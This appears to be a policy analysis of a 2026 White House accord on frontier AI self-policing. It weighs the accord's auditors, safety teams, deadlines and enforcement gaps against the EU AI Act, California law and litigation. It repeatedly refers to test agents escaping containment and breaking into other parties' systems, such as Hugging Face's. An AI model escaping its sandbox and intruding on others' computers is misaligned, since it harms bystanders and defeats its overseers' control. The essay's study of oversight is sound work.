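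A board committee of independent directors should receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal reviewers and the external auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. A committee like this could have given OpenAI's worried employees someone more senior to appeal to. It would be weakest where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, for instance, so he can replace directors who displease him.

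The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text comes closest to legislation in a sentence beginning "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

Most of this resembles the system that checks large American companies' accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires listed companies to have internal financial controls and an audit committee of independent directors. Outside auditors must assess the controls at the larger companies, and investors can read the auditor's opinion in the annual report. The act also created a public board that inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord copies the checks inside the company but leaves out the inspectors, the penalties and the published opinion.

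The layers are also less independent than they look. Suppose an agent can escape from a test environment through a gap in the controls, and the internal reviewers and the external auditor each have a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that both miss it is 25% if the auditor does its own testing, but 50% if the auditor only reads the internal team's reports, because it then cannot find anything the team missed. The board committee makes managers act on reports, but it does not improve these odds because it relies on other people to write them.

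No layer includes a promise to pause training or hold back a model until the company has fixed a fault. The accord requires less in this respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which most of the same companies signed and which nominally still apply.

### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. At the signing, Trump spoke of appointing about ten people to watch over the companies. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how auditors and boards are supposed to work.

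The task force met the companies and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published on 3 December. All its dates are still in the future. The first two columns below are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
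| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far off the dates in the roadmap can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides what counts as a minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check the company's progress | Whether a company whose committee does not meet has missed anything |

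The timetable is the best evidence so far that somebody is supervising the accord. The White House commitments of 2023 had no comparable dates. But the companies could meet every deadline without making any model safer. For example, a company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and give the auditor nothing to inspect until summer.

### The case for self-policing

Trump and his advisers believe that companies understand their models better than any official could. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters after the signing. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

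The argument from expertise is partly right, since few people outside the leading companies have tried to contain an agent as capable as theirs. But the auditors will also be outsiders. If they can learn enough about a model to assess its controls, a government inspector with the same access and a competitive salary could too.

Huang argues that AI companies have an incentive to be safe. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." Customers have reason to avoid a supplier whose agents might break into their systems, and the rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its six-week delay fits this view. But trust is a weaker incentive when the victim is not a customer. Hugging Face did not choose to be part of OpenAI's test and could not have protected itself by buying from someone else.

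Speed is a stronger argument for the accord. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have hired external auditors within 93 days of signing. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and took a year to sign a milder one, which requires no audits. Illinois made annual audits compulsory in July 2026, but they will not start until some time after January 2027. AI agents were breaking into other people's systems during the summer, so it matters whether a remedy takes three months or two years.

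Congress has little to offer in the meantime. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Obsolescence is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to legislate at all, because a law can set out who must be audited and what happens if they refuse, and leave the tests to experts. The EU did roughly this with its Code of Practice.

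David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was the most satisfied with the accord, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Two signatories were more cautious. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg told reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

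### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers can reduce the danger. He argues that the race leads companies into unsafe decisions whose harms fall on the public. In the earlier example of two companies, each gained by proceeding whatever the other did. An accord without any provision for holding back leaves those incentives unchanged.

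In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them, so it is difficult to credit the accord for them. For example, Anthropic was already giving outside evaluators access, and OpenAI was rebuilding its training environment after its pauses. The accord is more likely to make a difference at xAI, which received an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's July grades.

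Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing, because hacking incidents would have more serious consequences as models improved. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable, and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

Trump weakened the accord on the day he signed it. Companies tend to do more voluntarily when they expect a law otherwise, as Maxwell and colleagues found with toxic chemicals. The sentence about codifying the accord is a mild threat of regulation, but Trump undercut it a few hours before the signing when he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. The Democrats' victory in November has probably done more to revive that threat than anything in the accord.

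If a company broke its word, the president could deny it federal contracts, as he tried to do with Anthropic in February, but he would choose when to do so and against whom. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Nobody has shown that the donation affected the accord. A regulator with published rules and a duty to give reasons would still be easier to trust than a president who has taken one signatory's side and fought another in court.

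### What binding law did about the same incidents

The incidents also tested the laws that already existed, and so far those laws have not produced much either.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

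The Commission may have trouble proving a violation. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could use. It is weaker if the company was already selling the model in Europe, or if the exemption was meant for harmless experiments, not ones that damage other people's computers. OpenAI also made its first disclosure 12 days before the Commission's powers began, which may give its lawyers another argument.

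California's SB 53 was in force, but its reporting rules fit these incidents badly because a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt, and the break-ins apparently injured nobody. The state's attorney general could still sue a company that had promised in its published framework to contain its agents and then failed to take the precautions it described, although the fine would be small.

The most direct legal challenge was a class action that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, they allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law and argue, citing SB 53, that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

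That argument could matter well beyond this case. Legislators wrote most computer crime laws with human intruders in mind, and prosecutors usually have to show that somebody meant to break in. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, but a company whose agent escapes from a test has not used it to hack anyone in the ordinary sense. If a court holds a developer responsible anyway, every developer will have a financial reason to improve its containment, whether or not it signed the accord.

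Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply. But lawsuits are slow, and plaintiffs have to find out what happened inside the company and show that it harmed them. Lawsuits are also of little use against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay.

| | What it had produced by early December | What it could still do |
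|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A timetable for auditors, safety teams and standards | Embarrass a company that misses a date |
| EU AI Act | Questions to two companies, and reported plans to investigate them | Compel answers, restrict a model, impose large fines |
| California's SB 53 | No clear duty to report these incidents | Fine a company for breaking its own framework |
| Class action in San Francisco | A complaint against OpenAI | Make OpenAI pay, and set an example for other cases |

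The White House had six signatures within ten weeks of the first disclosure, while the Commission had not opened a formal investigation more than four months after that disclosure. But the Commission can compel a company to answer its questions, and the accord does not give Clayton's task force that power.

### Precision, coverage, verification and consequence

After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues proposed that such commitments be precise, well targeted and easy to verify. The 2026 accord can be judged by the same standards, and by what a company loses if it breaks its promise.

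The accord is precise enough about institutions that anyone can check whether a company has an external auditor, but it is vague about results. It does not specify how often an agent may escape, how quickly the company must notice, or which tests a model has to pass. The standards due on 31 January could fill some of these gaps, but each company will apparently write its own.

The accord covers some major developers but not others. Its six signatories include the three leading American developers and xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but not the accord. Nvidia signed the accord, although it is mainly a chipmaker and has fewer frontier models to control than the others. Mistral, Cohere and all the Chinese developers are also outside it. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling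 AI incidents, but Trump made clear he did not want to cooperate much further. A law like the one in Illinois applies to large developers whether or not they agree to it, but its weakness is that it comes from only one state.

Verification is the accord's main improvement on the 2023 promises, which included testing by outsiders but no regular audit of the companies' controls. It is also where a small change would help most. The companies will choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, the same arrangement produced largely false reports until researchers changed it. The accord also does not promise to publish what the auditors find. Companies therefore cannot use the audits to tell whether a competitor is being careful, so the audits do little to support conditional promises that could slow a race. The task force could ask to assign the auditors itself and to publish a short summary of each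 report. If the companies agreed, neither change would need a new law.

The accord fails on consequence because a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Some laws might still punish a company that lies about the accord. If a listed company falsely tells investors that an auditor has approved its controls, shareholders can sue. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, although Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. A company that copies the four layers into its California framework would have to follow them until it changed the framework. These laws give companies a reason to describe their controls accurately, but they are unlikely to penalize a company that openly abandons the accord.

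The audits will also create written records. If an auditor warns a company in March that its agents can reach the internet, and the agents break into a hospital's computers in May, the hospital's lawyers will want to see that warning. This could make managers take the auditor more seriously, or it could tempt them to hire one who writes vague reports. A duty to publish the findings would remove much of that temptation, because everyone could see that the reports were vague.

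The accord can therefore achieve some of what a law would, and sooner, with companies that want to cooperate. It cannot force other companies to cooperate, or make even a willing company wait for a dangerous fault to be fixed when waiting is expensive.

### What to look for in early 2027

In the first week of January, each of the six companies should be able to name its auditor. If a company announces only that it has "engaged a leading firm", outsiders will learn very little. It would be more useful to know whether the auditor can examine unreleased models and speak to staff in private, and whether the company can edit the auditor's report. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025, so an auditor that could publish without the company's approval would be progress.

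The companies should have their minimum standards by 1 February. The standards would be useful if they were specific enough that a reader could imagine a company violating them. For example, "no test agent may have a route to the live internet" is specific enough, but "appropriate safeguards for agentic systems" is not. It would also be encouraging if the six sets of standards were similar, since the companies have promised to develop best practices together, and if Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed, adopted them too.

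The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide to whether the controls are working. If companies report four in one quarter and eight in the next, their agents may be escaping twice as often, or their new teams may be detecting a larger share of the escapes. More useful measures would be how long each agent was loose before anyone noticed, and whether the company or the victim noticed first. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes on 20 September. If the other five companies published similar figures and the times got shorter, that would be good evidence that the controls were working.

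How Clayton's task force responded to a missed deadline would also be informative. It could name the company, explain what it had failed to do and set a new date, or it could quietly drop the matter. Any difference in how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI for the same lapse would be especially informative.

The most convincing evidence that the accord can stand in for a law would be an auditor's finding that cost a company money. For instance, an auditor might report that a new model's containment was inadequate, and the board committee might then delay its release by two months while a rival launched on time. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop work in 2026, but nobody outside either company had the authority to require it.
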